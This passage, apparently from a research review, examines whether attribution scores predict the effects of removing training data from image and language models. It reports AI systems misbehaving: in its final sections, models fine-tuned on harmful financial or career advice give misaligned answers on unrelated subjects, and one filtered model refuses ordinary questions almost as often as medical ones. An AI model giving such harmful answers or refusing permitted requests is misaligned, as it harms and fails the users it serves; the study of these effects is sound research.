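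On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity had an LDS competitive with TRAK's, especially in the early steps of generation. But deleting the images TRAK ranked highest changed the output more than deleting the most similar ones, at all three removal sizes. LDS therefore overstated how well pixel similarity chooses images to remove. The comparison is inexact because the removal test covered only one later part of generation, from step 400 to step 300 of a countdown from 1,000.

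LDS remains the more common test because its retrained models can be reused. Georgiev and colleagues could compute LDS for every method and image from the same 500 retrained models per dataset. The removal test needs a new model for each combination of image, method and removal size, so 50 images, three methods and three sizes require 450 models, and each additional image requires nine more.

Newer work on diffusion models also finds that chosen deletions have more effect than random ones. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports that removing the top-scored images from ArtBench2, a set of artworks, changed the retrained model more systematically than random deletions of the same size. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) deleted 1% to 5% of CIFAR-10 for each query. The effects of larger deletions were easier to tell apart from those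 of random ones, but the gains may level off beyond 3%. The paper adds that a method can reliably do better than random deletion while changing the generated images only slightly.

Beating random deletion is also an easy test to pass. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applied the removal test to a small three-layer network, using scores from the trained network and from an untrained one with random initial parameters. Both sets of scores beat random deletion. The untrained network contains no information about the effects of training, so its scores presumably work by identifying examples that resemble the query.

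A method can also do better simply by choosing examples from the query's own class, which some methods favour anyway. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore restricts deletions to that class, so a method has to identify which of its members matter most. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the task still differs from predicting the effect of removing the whole class.

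### A medical effect size

Most of these experiments measure the effect on one query at a time, but someone who removes a topic usually cares about performance on many queries. *Attributing Cohen's d* (Snel and Schulz, 2026) tested whether influence functions can find training examples that affect a statistic computed over hundreds or thousands of people.

Snel and Schulz trained models to predict the age of healthy people from brain scans or from substances in the blood. When such a model overestimates a patient's age, doctors can read the gap between predicted and actual age as a sign of disease. A useful model gives larger gaps for patients than for healthy people of the same age and sex. Snel and Schulz measured this difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two groups' average gaps by their pooled standard deviation. They suspected that some supposedly healthy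 people in the training data had undiagnosed disease, which would train the model to ignore signs of illness.

They used influence functions to estimate how removing each of 40,000 training subjects would change Cohen's d. They computed the scores on half of the patients and matched controls, then measured the effect of the removals on the other half. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

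| Disease | Nothing removed | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.60 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

Deliberate removals gave a larger effect size than random ones for every disease, at every removal level and in every repetition. Random removals hardly changed the effect size, even when they took out half the data. A test based only on random halves would therefore have contained very little variation to predict, even though choosing which subjects to train on could more than double the effect size for two of the diseases.

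This is strong evidence that influence scores can guide large removals and that the benefits of those removals can carry over to new people. The model was a ridge regression, a regularised linear model for which the influence of a single example is easy to compute accurately. When Snel and Schulz ranked the subjects by exact leave-one-out retraining instead, at least 98.9% of the top 10% were the same people. The experiment used only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that the scores could have predicted a Cohen's d of 1.44.

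The removed people also did not form a coherent group, as a topic would. Even for diabetes, where the difference was clearest, average HbA1c, a standard measure of blood sugar control, was only 0.16 standard deviations higher among the top-scored 10% than among similar people who stayed in the training set, so many people with equally high levels must have remained. Removing everyone above a certain level would be a targeted removal and could have quite a different effect.

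### Removing a whole class

The removals chosen for single CIFAR-10 images also leave much related material in place. The largest deletion by Georgiev and colleagues leaves at least 80% of any class. The largest in the main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues leaves at least 74%, and a deletion of 5% of the dataset leaves at least half.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, trained one diffusion model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten more models that each left out a different class entirely. For each of 2,048 generated images, they used a bound on the image's log-probability to compare how well the full model and each reduced model explained it. They treated the class whose removal made the biggest difference as the correct answer. They then combined each attribution method's scores for individual training images into one score per class and tested whether these class scores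 identified the correct class.

They compared TRAK and two later gradient-based methods for diffusion models, D-TRAK and DAS, with CLIP similarity. Their own method, GUDA, approximates the retrained model by fine-tuning the full model to forget a class. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the ten classes and the correct ordering.

| Method | Most influential class identified | Rank correlation over classes |
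|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.03 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 0.26 |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 0.25 |
| DAS | 71.6% | 0.27 |
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.27 |

D-TRAK and DAS both beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so their scores clearly contain information about the removal of whole classes. But CLIP similarity, which uses no information about how the diffusion model learned, did better than D-TRAK and only about five percentage points worse than DAS. Recognising that a picture of a horse depends mostly on other pictures of horses is enough to achieve most of DAS's accuracy.

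All the rank correlations are low, even for GUDA, which imitates the deletion directly. Some of this is probably noise, because each class had only one retrained model and most classes have little effect on a given image. TRAK's failure is also hard to interpret. Georgiev and colleagues had successfully used a version of it to choose which images to remove from diffusion models' training data, and Murata and colleagues attribute its poor result here to the difficulty of adapting influence functions to models that generate images without a prompt. The experiment shows that a method with a good record on other tests can be nearly useless for whole classes, but it doesn't prove that combining the scores caused the failure.

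Murata and colleagues ran a second test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They fine-tuned it on 60 artistic styles and then left out 16 of the styles, one at a time. GUDA identified the most influential style for 45.6% of 320 generated images, and CLIP similarity did so for 33.8%. A method that scores individual training images by making the model forget the generated image was right for only 4.7%, slightly below the 6.25% expected from guessing. Yet its rank correlation over all the styles was 0.15, higher than the 0.12 for CLIP similarity. LDS can have the same problem, because a rank correlation gives no extra weight to the most influential removal.

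### Language models

There is less evidence for language models, and the effects are mostly small. Bae and colleagues evaluated Source on GPT-2 with LDS but did not run the removal test on that model. *ALinFiK* (2025) ran a removal test on Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion parameters), trained on WikiText-2. It removed the 10% of training data that each method rated most valuable and retrained the model with five seeds. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

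| Data removed | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.660 | |
| Random 10% | 19.679 | 0.019 |
| Top 10% by keyword search (BM25) | 19.681 | 0.021 |
| Top 10% by LoGra | 19.708 | 0.048 |
| Top 10% by RapidIn | 19.715 | 0.055 |
| Top 10% by ALinFiK | 19.717 | 0.056 |

Removing the data selected by the three gradient-based methods at the bottom of the table raised perplexity two and a half to three times as much as a random deletion did. But the largest increase was only 0.3% of the original perplexity. The scores had some success in finding the more useful passages, but the model could learn nearly everything in those passages from the remaining 90% of the data.

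Li and colleagues ran a larger version with GPT-2-small and the whole of WikiText-103, removing either the passages that each method ranked highest or those it ranked lowest. At the three larger removal sizes, the methods ranked in the same order as on LDS. This is the best evidence that LDS can help choose between methods for planning deletions from a language model's training data. Deleting passages also shortened the training run, so not all of the change in the model was due to the missing content. Comparing the removal of high-ranked passages with the removal of low-ranked ones largely avoids this problem, because both shorten training by the same amount.

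Both experiments removed the top-ranked passages rather than a whole subject, as did the earlier experiment by Quirke and colleagues on biosecurity data, so other passages on the same subjects could stay in the corpus. Redundancy also makes the scores less reliable. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* changed one property of a language model's training corpus at a time, keeping the training procedure fixed, and found that attribution methods performed worse when the corpus contained more redundant documents. A large topic in a web corpus is likely to have many such documents, so good results on cleaner datasets may overstate how well the scores would work there.

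## What else changes when a whole region of the corpus is removed?

Deleting a topic changes the composition of the training data as well as its size. The retrained model has to answer questions on the topic without having trained on close examples, and every other subject makes up a larger share of its training. This is called distribution shift, meaning that the data differ in distribution from the data used to build or test a method. Random subsets have nearly the same composition as the full corpus, so benchmarks built on them involve almost no such shift.

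Most of the evidence comes from studies that removed part of a corpus and trained new language models on the rest. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) left out one source at a time from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, research papers and code. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) deleted documents with terms related to biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of text from 4chan, a forum with many abusive posts. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) withheld narrow skills and subjects, including the programming language Rust and replies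 to check in chess.

None of these five studies compared its results with an attribution method's predictions. They show the effects a method would have to predict, but not whether any method fails to predict them. Murata and colleagues made this comparison for images when they removed whole classes.

| Study | Largest model | Removed | Effect on the amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | One of nine sources, 1% to 27% of the data | Smaller dataset |
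| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of pretraining documents | Same number of tokens, with some text repeated |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical text, 3% to 50% of tokens in a test of different thresholds | Medical tokens no longer count towards the loss |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | 4chan posts, up to a quarter of the data | Fewer tokens, same amount of clean text |
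| Marosi and Antal (Rust) | 7 billion | 97% of Rust text, which made up 0.2% of the corpus | Models compared at equal loss on other text |

### Learning from what remains

Chess gives an unusually clear example of what a model can learn about a topic from the rest of the corpus. Marosi and Antal trained models with 9.7 million parameters to predict the next move in written-out games. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and must respond. They withheld 90% of the training signal for these positions. The games stayed in the text, but the model's errors on most replies to check did not affect its parameters.

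These models reached a fixed level of skill at escaping check only after their loss on other positions had fallen by a further 0.40 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). Withholding the same amount of signal from random positions caused no delay.

Marosi and Antal explain the delay with a short formula. Let f be the share of a skill's examples that the model still learns from, and b the support from the rest of the corpus, measured relative to what the skill's own examples contribute. If q is the probability of a legal escape rather than a move that leaves the king under attack, then for models with equal loss on other positions:

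$$\ln\frac{q_f}{1-q_f}-\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}=\ln\frac{f+b}{1+b}$$

The earlier constructed example about a chemical reaction has the same form. Its output was ln(k + u), where k is the number of topic documents and u is the number of outside documents. Keeping a share f of the topic documents and all the outside documents therefore changes the output by exactly this amount, with b = u/k.

In the chess models, b fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as training progressed. The table shows the drops in log-odds that the formula gives for a single position.

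| Support from the rest of the corpus (b) | Half the examples withheld | Twice that drop | All examples withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 2.04 |
| 0.015 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 4.21 |

Extrapolating linearly from the effect of withholding half the examples would therefore underestimate the loss by a factor of 1.8 early in training and 3.1 later, when the model is better.

The formula matched 15 partly trained chess models with a typical error of 0.039 in log-odds. It was also fairly accurate for 7-billion-parameter models that learned from 30% of the statements of countries' capitals. It did much worse on several other skills, such as closing brackets, unless Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters. It also needs a value for b, which they measured on a model trained without any of the skill's examples. The formula can therefore estimate the effect of partial removal only after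 someone has carried out the full removal.

A model can learn one part of a skill well and another part badly from the rest of the corpus. A chess model with 64 million parameters that never learned from replies to check put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But on the same positions, when there were several legal replies, its highest-rated legal reply was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

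Grammar may also be fairly easy to learn indirectly. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing every sentence with a particular construction from the training data had little effect on models' judgements of which sentences were grammatical. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes earlier work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models still handled them, thanks to related phrases. It also describes a conflicting result by Oba and colleagues, who added invented words to the training data and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones. The models' success in the removal experiments might therefore partly reflect examples that the filters missed.

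*Under the Influence* is the closest of the language-model studies to the comparison needed here, because it evaluates influence functions alongside retraining on filtered text. It removes up to 5.6 billion tokens, but it targets grammatical constructions rather than topics.

A missing fact is harder to infer when related material is removed too. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by training an English model further on Persian text. Removing the sentences that stated a fact left one measure of recall at 30.1%. Removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the fact's subject lowered it to 24.4%, about the same as the original English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of random text hardly changed accuracy. Sentences that don't state a fact can evidently still help a model recall it, so the measured drop in recall depends on which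 sentences count as "on the topic".

Source labels can be a poor guide to where the useful material is. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic papers, 13% of the data, performance on academic questions rose by 2.2%, although they had expected the papers to help. Removing Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages, lowered performance on the same questions by 5.9%. They suggest that web pages and books cover much of the same academic material. Performance on biomedical questions was closer to the expected pattern, falling by 5.8% without PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and by 4.6% without Common Crawl.

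### A different mixture

If a topic makes up a share s of the corpus, removing it raises the share of every other subject from w to:

$$w'=\frac{w}{1-s}$$

Removing a topic that makes up 20% of the corpus raises every other topic's share by a quarter. Removing Common Crawl from the Pile, where it was 27% of the data, raises the other shares by 37%. O'Brien and colleagues' filter raises them by about 9%, if the deleted documents were of average length, and removing Rust raises them by only 0.2%. The change in mixture can matter a great deal after removing a major source, but it is usually negligible for a narrow topic.

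A change in a subject's share of the corpus matters most when a model's ability depends sharply on that share. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, recall of invented biographies jumped when their share of the mixture rose from 30% to 40%. Deleting unrelated text that made up a quarter of the 30% mixture would also raise the biographies' share to 40%, and the model might then learn thousands of facts from them.

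Conversely, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) concludes that filtering can remove a rare rule from a model without deleting any example of it. The paper studied a rule that small language models learn and then lose during training: using a person's name to choose the right pronoun, even when another pronoun is more common in the text. In a synthetic corpus, changing how often each pronoun appeared was enough to make a model with 11.5 million parameters lose the rule. An attribution method might score every example of the rule correctly and still miss the loss, because it comes from a change in the surrounding text. The evidence is limited to one type of rule in very small models.

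### What replaces the topic

After deleting a topic, an experimenter has to decide whether to train on fewer tokens or replace the deleted ones. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, with 20 billion on the topic and 10 billion on cooking, an unrelated subject.

| Experiment | Total tokens (billions) | Cooking tokens (billions) | Cooking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 100 | 10 | 10% |
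| Random fifth removed | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Topic removed, shorter training | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Topic removed, remaining text partly repeated | 100 | 12.5, of which 2.5 repeated | 12.5% |
| Topic removed, new text added in the same proportions | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| Topic replaced by text on a related subject | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The last four rows all describe "removing the topic", but they can give different results. Shorter training may weaken every ability a little. Repeating the remaining text avoids that but trains the model more on everything else. Substituting text on a related subject keeps the other topics' shares constant, but it may teach some of what the deleted documents taught.

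Each version also needs its own attribution forecast. The usual sum covers only the deleted documents. If the run stays the same length because the remaining text is repeated, each remaining document gets more weight, and a first-order forecast should include that. With T for the topic, s for its share of the corpus and τᵢ(q) for the scores, it becomes roughly:

$$\text{predicted change}\approx-\sum_{i\in T}\tau_i(q)+\frac{s}{1-s}\sum_{i\notin T}\tau_i(q)$$

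If a topic makes up 20% of the corpus, the second part is a quarter of the total score of everything else, which could outweigh the first part. New text needs its own scores. An influence function can provide them, but a linear datamodel can't, because it has no coefficients for documents that were never in its corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues' models show how much the replacement might matter. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher proportion of science and instructions. For one model, they filtered both stages by deleting every document with at least two suspicious terms. Another model had the same web text, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents. They deleted only those that failed, about 5% of that stage's documents, and replaced them with flagged documents that had passed, to keep the amount of science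 similar.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 25% on the two biothreat tests. The first test gives the model all four answers at once, while in the second the model rates each answer separately. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects, and in LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Training data | Biothreat, answers shown | Biothreat, answers rated separately | MMLU | LAMBADA |
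|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Keyword filter in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Keyword filter, then classifier and replacement | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |

Both filters greatly reduced biothreat knowledge with little or no harm to general ability. This is good evidence that removing a topic can mainly affect the targeted knowledge, even when the filter also removes a lot of harmless text. But the two filtered models differ by almost seven points on LAMBADA, a test unrelated to biology, which is more than either filter changed the MMLU score. The difference comes from the final tenth of training, although some of it may be random variation between runs.

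Added text can even have a larger effect than the removal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether discussions of AI in the training data influence how a model behaves when it plays the part of an AI. Removing those discussions with a keyword filter reduced harmful choices. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, reduced them far more, from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. An experimenter who removed the discussions and filled the space with such stories could easily attribute the stories' effect to the removal.

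Another option is to edit the text instead of deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on a detoxified corpus made models much less toxic and barely affected their performance on other tasks, though their writing became slightly worse. Strong editing can make a model's output more repetitive and remove sarcasm or emotional intensity.

Researchers can separate the effect of missing content from the effect of less training by fixing the number of parameter updates. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. Its corpus contains 5,000 synthetic tasks, and each retrained model gets as many updates as the original, with no new tasks to replace the deleted ones. The study tests attribution methods, but it uses their scores to choose which tasks to delete, so it doesn't test removing a whole topic.

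Longpre and colleagues' datasets shrank with each removal. When they removed the most toxic 24% of C4, a collection of web text, average performance on question-answering tasks fell by 2.0%, though they caution that the smaller dataset may be partly responsible. Another of their comparisons suggests that size isn't the main factor. Removing the 27% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest in quality raised average performance by 1.2%, while removing roughly the 27% it rated highest lowered performance by 3.1%. The two resulting datasets were the same size, so the difference must come from their content or from random variation between runs.

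### Side effects on other abilities

Each attribution score applies to a single query. To forecast everything a removal would change, researchers would therefore need to choose queries for every ability that might depend on the deleted documents, including abilities that seem unrelated to them.

Removing a topic most obviously affects neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same as it on other subjects. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering single tokens harmed biology less than deleting whole documents, which also removed their non-medical passages.

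The filtering method had a less predictable effect on later safety training. Rathi and Radford taught the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Scores on medical exam questions would not show either result.

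Some side effects go beyond neighbouring subjects. When Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia, which is only 2% of the Pile, a combined measure of toxic output rose by 4.2%. Removing books, about 7% of the data, lowered the same measure by 6.2% but made the models slightly worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions. They trained one model for each removal, and parts of the toxicity measure vary a lot, so the Wikipedia result in particular may be noise.

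The effect of removing toxic text can reverse between the first stage of training and the finished model. Li, Chen and colleagues trained models on clean web text alone and on the same text with increasing amounts of 4chan posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These included a prompt asking for respectful answers, steering (changing a model's internal activations while it writes) and DPO (training the model on pairs of better and worse answers).

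The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, measured on prompts from a dataset called ToxiGen.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on clean text was less toxic than the other model before further treatment, but more toxic after any of the three treatments. An attribution method could therefore correctly find that 4chan posts make the pretrained model more toxic, yet a developer who deleted them for that reason could end up with a more toxic product, because the effect of the posts can reverse after treatment.

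Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the model's activations detected toxic text more accurately when its training data included 4chan posts. But steering the model away from toxicity worked best when these posts made up about 10% of the training data, and less well when they made up more.

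O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success by suggesting that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model can't easily acquire it without them. A general tendency, such as writing abusive text, doesn't require precise information and can arise from many sources. This is a plausible hypothesis. However, filtering out discussions of AI reduced harmful choices, which suggests that removing text can sometimes change tendencies too.

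Removing a topic from the corpus may leave related skills intact even when it eliminates specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biothreat questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They had lost the facts but could still read and use a technical biology text, presumably because they had learned how from the many other texts in the corpus.

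The model may also relearn the topic faster than its test scores suggest. Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on only 3% of the usual Rust text, predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model with the same loss on other text. When they restored the missing text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. By contrast, training O'Brien and colleagues' models on 300 million tokens of biothreat text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but that was only 0.055% of the amount of text in their pretraining, while the Rust experiment continued for up to 13%.

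A model's score after the removal is a poor guide to how quickly it will relearn. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that had almost none of a withheld skill. The scores correctly predicted which model would need less data to learn it in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. A better predictor was the performance of a model trained with the skill's examples, measured when it reached the same loss on other text. This gave the right order in 85% of pairs.

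## Does removing the top-scored documents remove a behaviour from a language model?

It often doesn't. In a 2026 experiment, Rosser and Lee scored about 25,000 training documents for their effect on seven behaviours of a language model, deleted the top-scored ones and retrained the model. This reduced most of the behaviours no more than deleting the same number of documents at random did. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

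The experiment, which Josh Engels and Neel Nanda supervised, concerned ways of answering, such as using bold text, rather than topics. The documents came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example conversations to turn it into an assistant. This stage can greatly affect safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests.

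### Scoring 25,000 documents

Rosser and Lee used OLMo-3 7B, a language model whose training data are public. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model is "mid-trained" on 100 billion tokens that include a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data. To save compute, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained a rank-64 adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies each layer.

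They chose behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions and a rubric, and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the answers. They then scored every training document in four ways. The first was EK-FAC, the influence-function method with the best LDS in Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2-small. The second, the activation score, compares the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. If h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the average activations on document x before and after, and v is the average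 change on questions that bring out the behaviour, the score is:

$$s_{\text{act}}(x)=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\big(h_1(x)-h_0(x)\big)$$

The third was a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the activations of answers that show the behaviour from those of answers that don't. The fourth was a judge, the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which rated each document from −5 to 5. Only EK-FAC estimates what training on a document did to the model's output. The probe and the judge measure whether the document contains signs of the behaviour.

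Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of documents, or about 2,500, and in a second round the top 25%. Each time, they trained a new adapter on the rest and compared it with one trained after a random removal of the same size. They needed the random baseline because any large deletion shortens training and can leave the model less well trained as an assistant. As they deleted more of the documents that the judge had linked to both-sides answers, the behaviour declined, but it declined just as much when they deleted documents at random.

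### Six stubborn behaviours and one exception

The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 50 documents (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and 300 (1.2%) contained the word "feeling" at all. The top 10% is 2,500 documents, several times as many as all of these combined. Yet removing the top 10% by any method's scores did not make the model use the phrase any less.

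The scores may partly explain the failure. Rosser and Lee told the judge to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference to the user or reluctance to disagree. It may therefore have ranked some deferential answers about other subjects above documents that openly validate feelings. But this can't explain why the other three methods failed too.

Removing the documents that the probe linked to ethical frameworks sharply reduced that behaviour, but this apparent success was a failed training run. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on everything else, so it had barely become an assistant.

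Rosser and Lee also trained one adapter only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models still leaned liberal and presented both sides of questions, although their training data had little to do with politics. They also used bold text and validated feelings, but these behaviours were weaker. Refusal did not increase.

This fits the removal results, in which refusal was the only behaviour that targeted deletion clearly reduced. To check causation, Rosser and Lee added the top quarter of refusal documents, as ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding-only data. Refusal returned and rose above its level in the model trained without the top 10%, so the scores did find documents that affect refusal.

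A program can find every instance of bold text, so Rosser and Lee could intervene more directly by deleting the bold markers from training documents and keeping the words. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. This result is less certain than the others. In a quick, informal replication, removing the markers from other parts of the data did lower this share, and the mid-trained model already used bold text much more often than Rosser and Lee had measured.

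### A test with known harmful documents

To check whether the scoring methods were at fault, Rosser and Lee tested them on data where they knew which documents were responsible. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then removed the 6,000 documents that each method scored highest, so a perfect method would have removed all the risky advice and nothing else. They generated 100 answers to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o judge them.

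| Method of removal | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 (50.3%) | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 (70.8%) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation score | 4,058 (67.6%) | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 (76.4%) | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 (97.3%) | 163 | 0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 (100%) | 0 | 0% |

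Removing half of the harmful documents at random eliminated only a quarter of the misalignment. By linear extrapolation, removing all 6,000 would lower the rate by about 9.5 percentage points, to 9.2%. The actual rate was zero, so the extrapolation understates the effect of complete removal by a factor of about two. This factor is rough because it depends on one small difference between two measured rates. The mixture also changed, since the data was still half harmful after random removal but contained only ordinary conversations after complete removal.

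The control therefore suggests that a filter has to catch nearly all of the responsible documents to work reliably. Leftover examples were also why *Concept-TRAK* rejected LDS for image generators. In the main experiment, nobody knew how many documents were responsible for each behaviour, and removing the top-scored 10% or 25% may have left many of them in place.

But the number of harmful documents left can't be the whole explanation. The activation score removed 191 fewer harmful documents than EK-FAC, yet the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers. With about 800 answers per model, sampling error is roughly one percentage point for rates of this size. The gap between EK-FAC and random removal could therefore be sampling error, but the six-point gap between EK-FAC and the activation score is too large for that. Either the two methods removed different harmful documents, some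 of which had more effect on the model than others, or the retraining runs differed by chance. We can't tell which, because the results give only one rate per method, with no spread over repeated runs.

### Unequal documents

Some harmful documents affect a model's behaviour more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OLMo-3 7B model on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of it harmful. They then removed different parts of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each removal, varying the starting parameters and document order. With the full set, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

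Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally increased with influence across the groups, not just at the extremes. The top group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group produced a rate about 20 points lower.

Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, on a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time and EK-FAC only 91.7% of the time, yet they found that EK-FAC was the better filter. This supports the idea that which harmful documents a method removes matters as well as how many. It also conflicts with EK-FAC's weak result in Rosser and Lee's control. One possible reason is that Paulo and colleagues computed influence on a contrast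 between aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which cancels out whatever the answers have in common.

Although the ranking was informative, removing the top-scored documents reduced misalignment by only five points. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. The documents are therefore highly redundant, and removing the top 20% leaves sixteen times as many as that 5% sample. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that training on the top-scored 10% to 20% of a mixed dataset could make a model much more "evil" than training on the whole set, but it also found that removing the top-scored examples reduced the trait substantially.

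### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that persist. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint signals spread over all the data, in which case removing a small set of documents would not eliminate them. Or the model may have learned them earlier as part of an assistant persona, a character with many traits. Fine-tuning would then only elicit the persona, and almost any set of assistant conversations could do that, even conversations about code.

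To find out which behaviours the mid-trained model already had, they started its reasoning with the word "Okay", which made it act more like an assistant. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model. A substantial gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that coding-only training had produced less strongly. The results were similar when they counted only usable assistant answers.

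In a further test, Rosser and Lee took answers from the official fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model produced most of the behaviours by itself. Validated feelings and refusal were the exceptions, so Rosser and Lee conclude that fine-tuning taught these two.

Whether fine-tuning taught a behaviour explains much, but not all, of what a filter can remove. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model both to refuse requests and to validate users' feelings, yet only refusal clearly changed when the top-scored documents were deleted. A behaviour taught by fine-tuning can have many sources in the data, or sources that the scores miss.

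*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests elicitation on 100 simple behaviours, such as answering in a particular script, language or format. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on a billion tokens, neither examples in the prompt nor small adapters could make it produce any of 42 writing systems. In the supervised fine-tuned version, two examples in the prompt brought out 91 of the 100 behaviours. A prompt changes no parameters, so the model must have already learned these abilities. Deleting documents from a later stage of training would not necessarily remove these abilities.

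OLMo-3's mid-training data include Tulu-3, an older collection from which the developers built part of the fine-tuning set. Deleting a conversation from the fine-tuning set may therefore leave similar ones in the mid-training data. By contrast, Rathi and Radford's pretraining filters did remove medical knowledge, because the model had no earlier stage in which to learn it.

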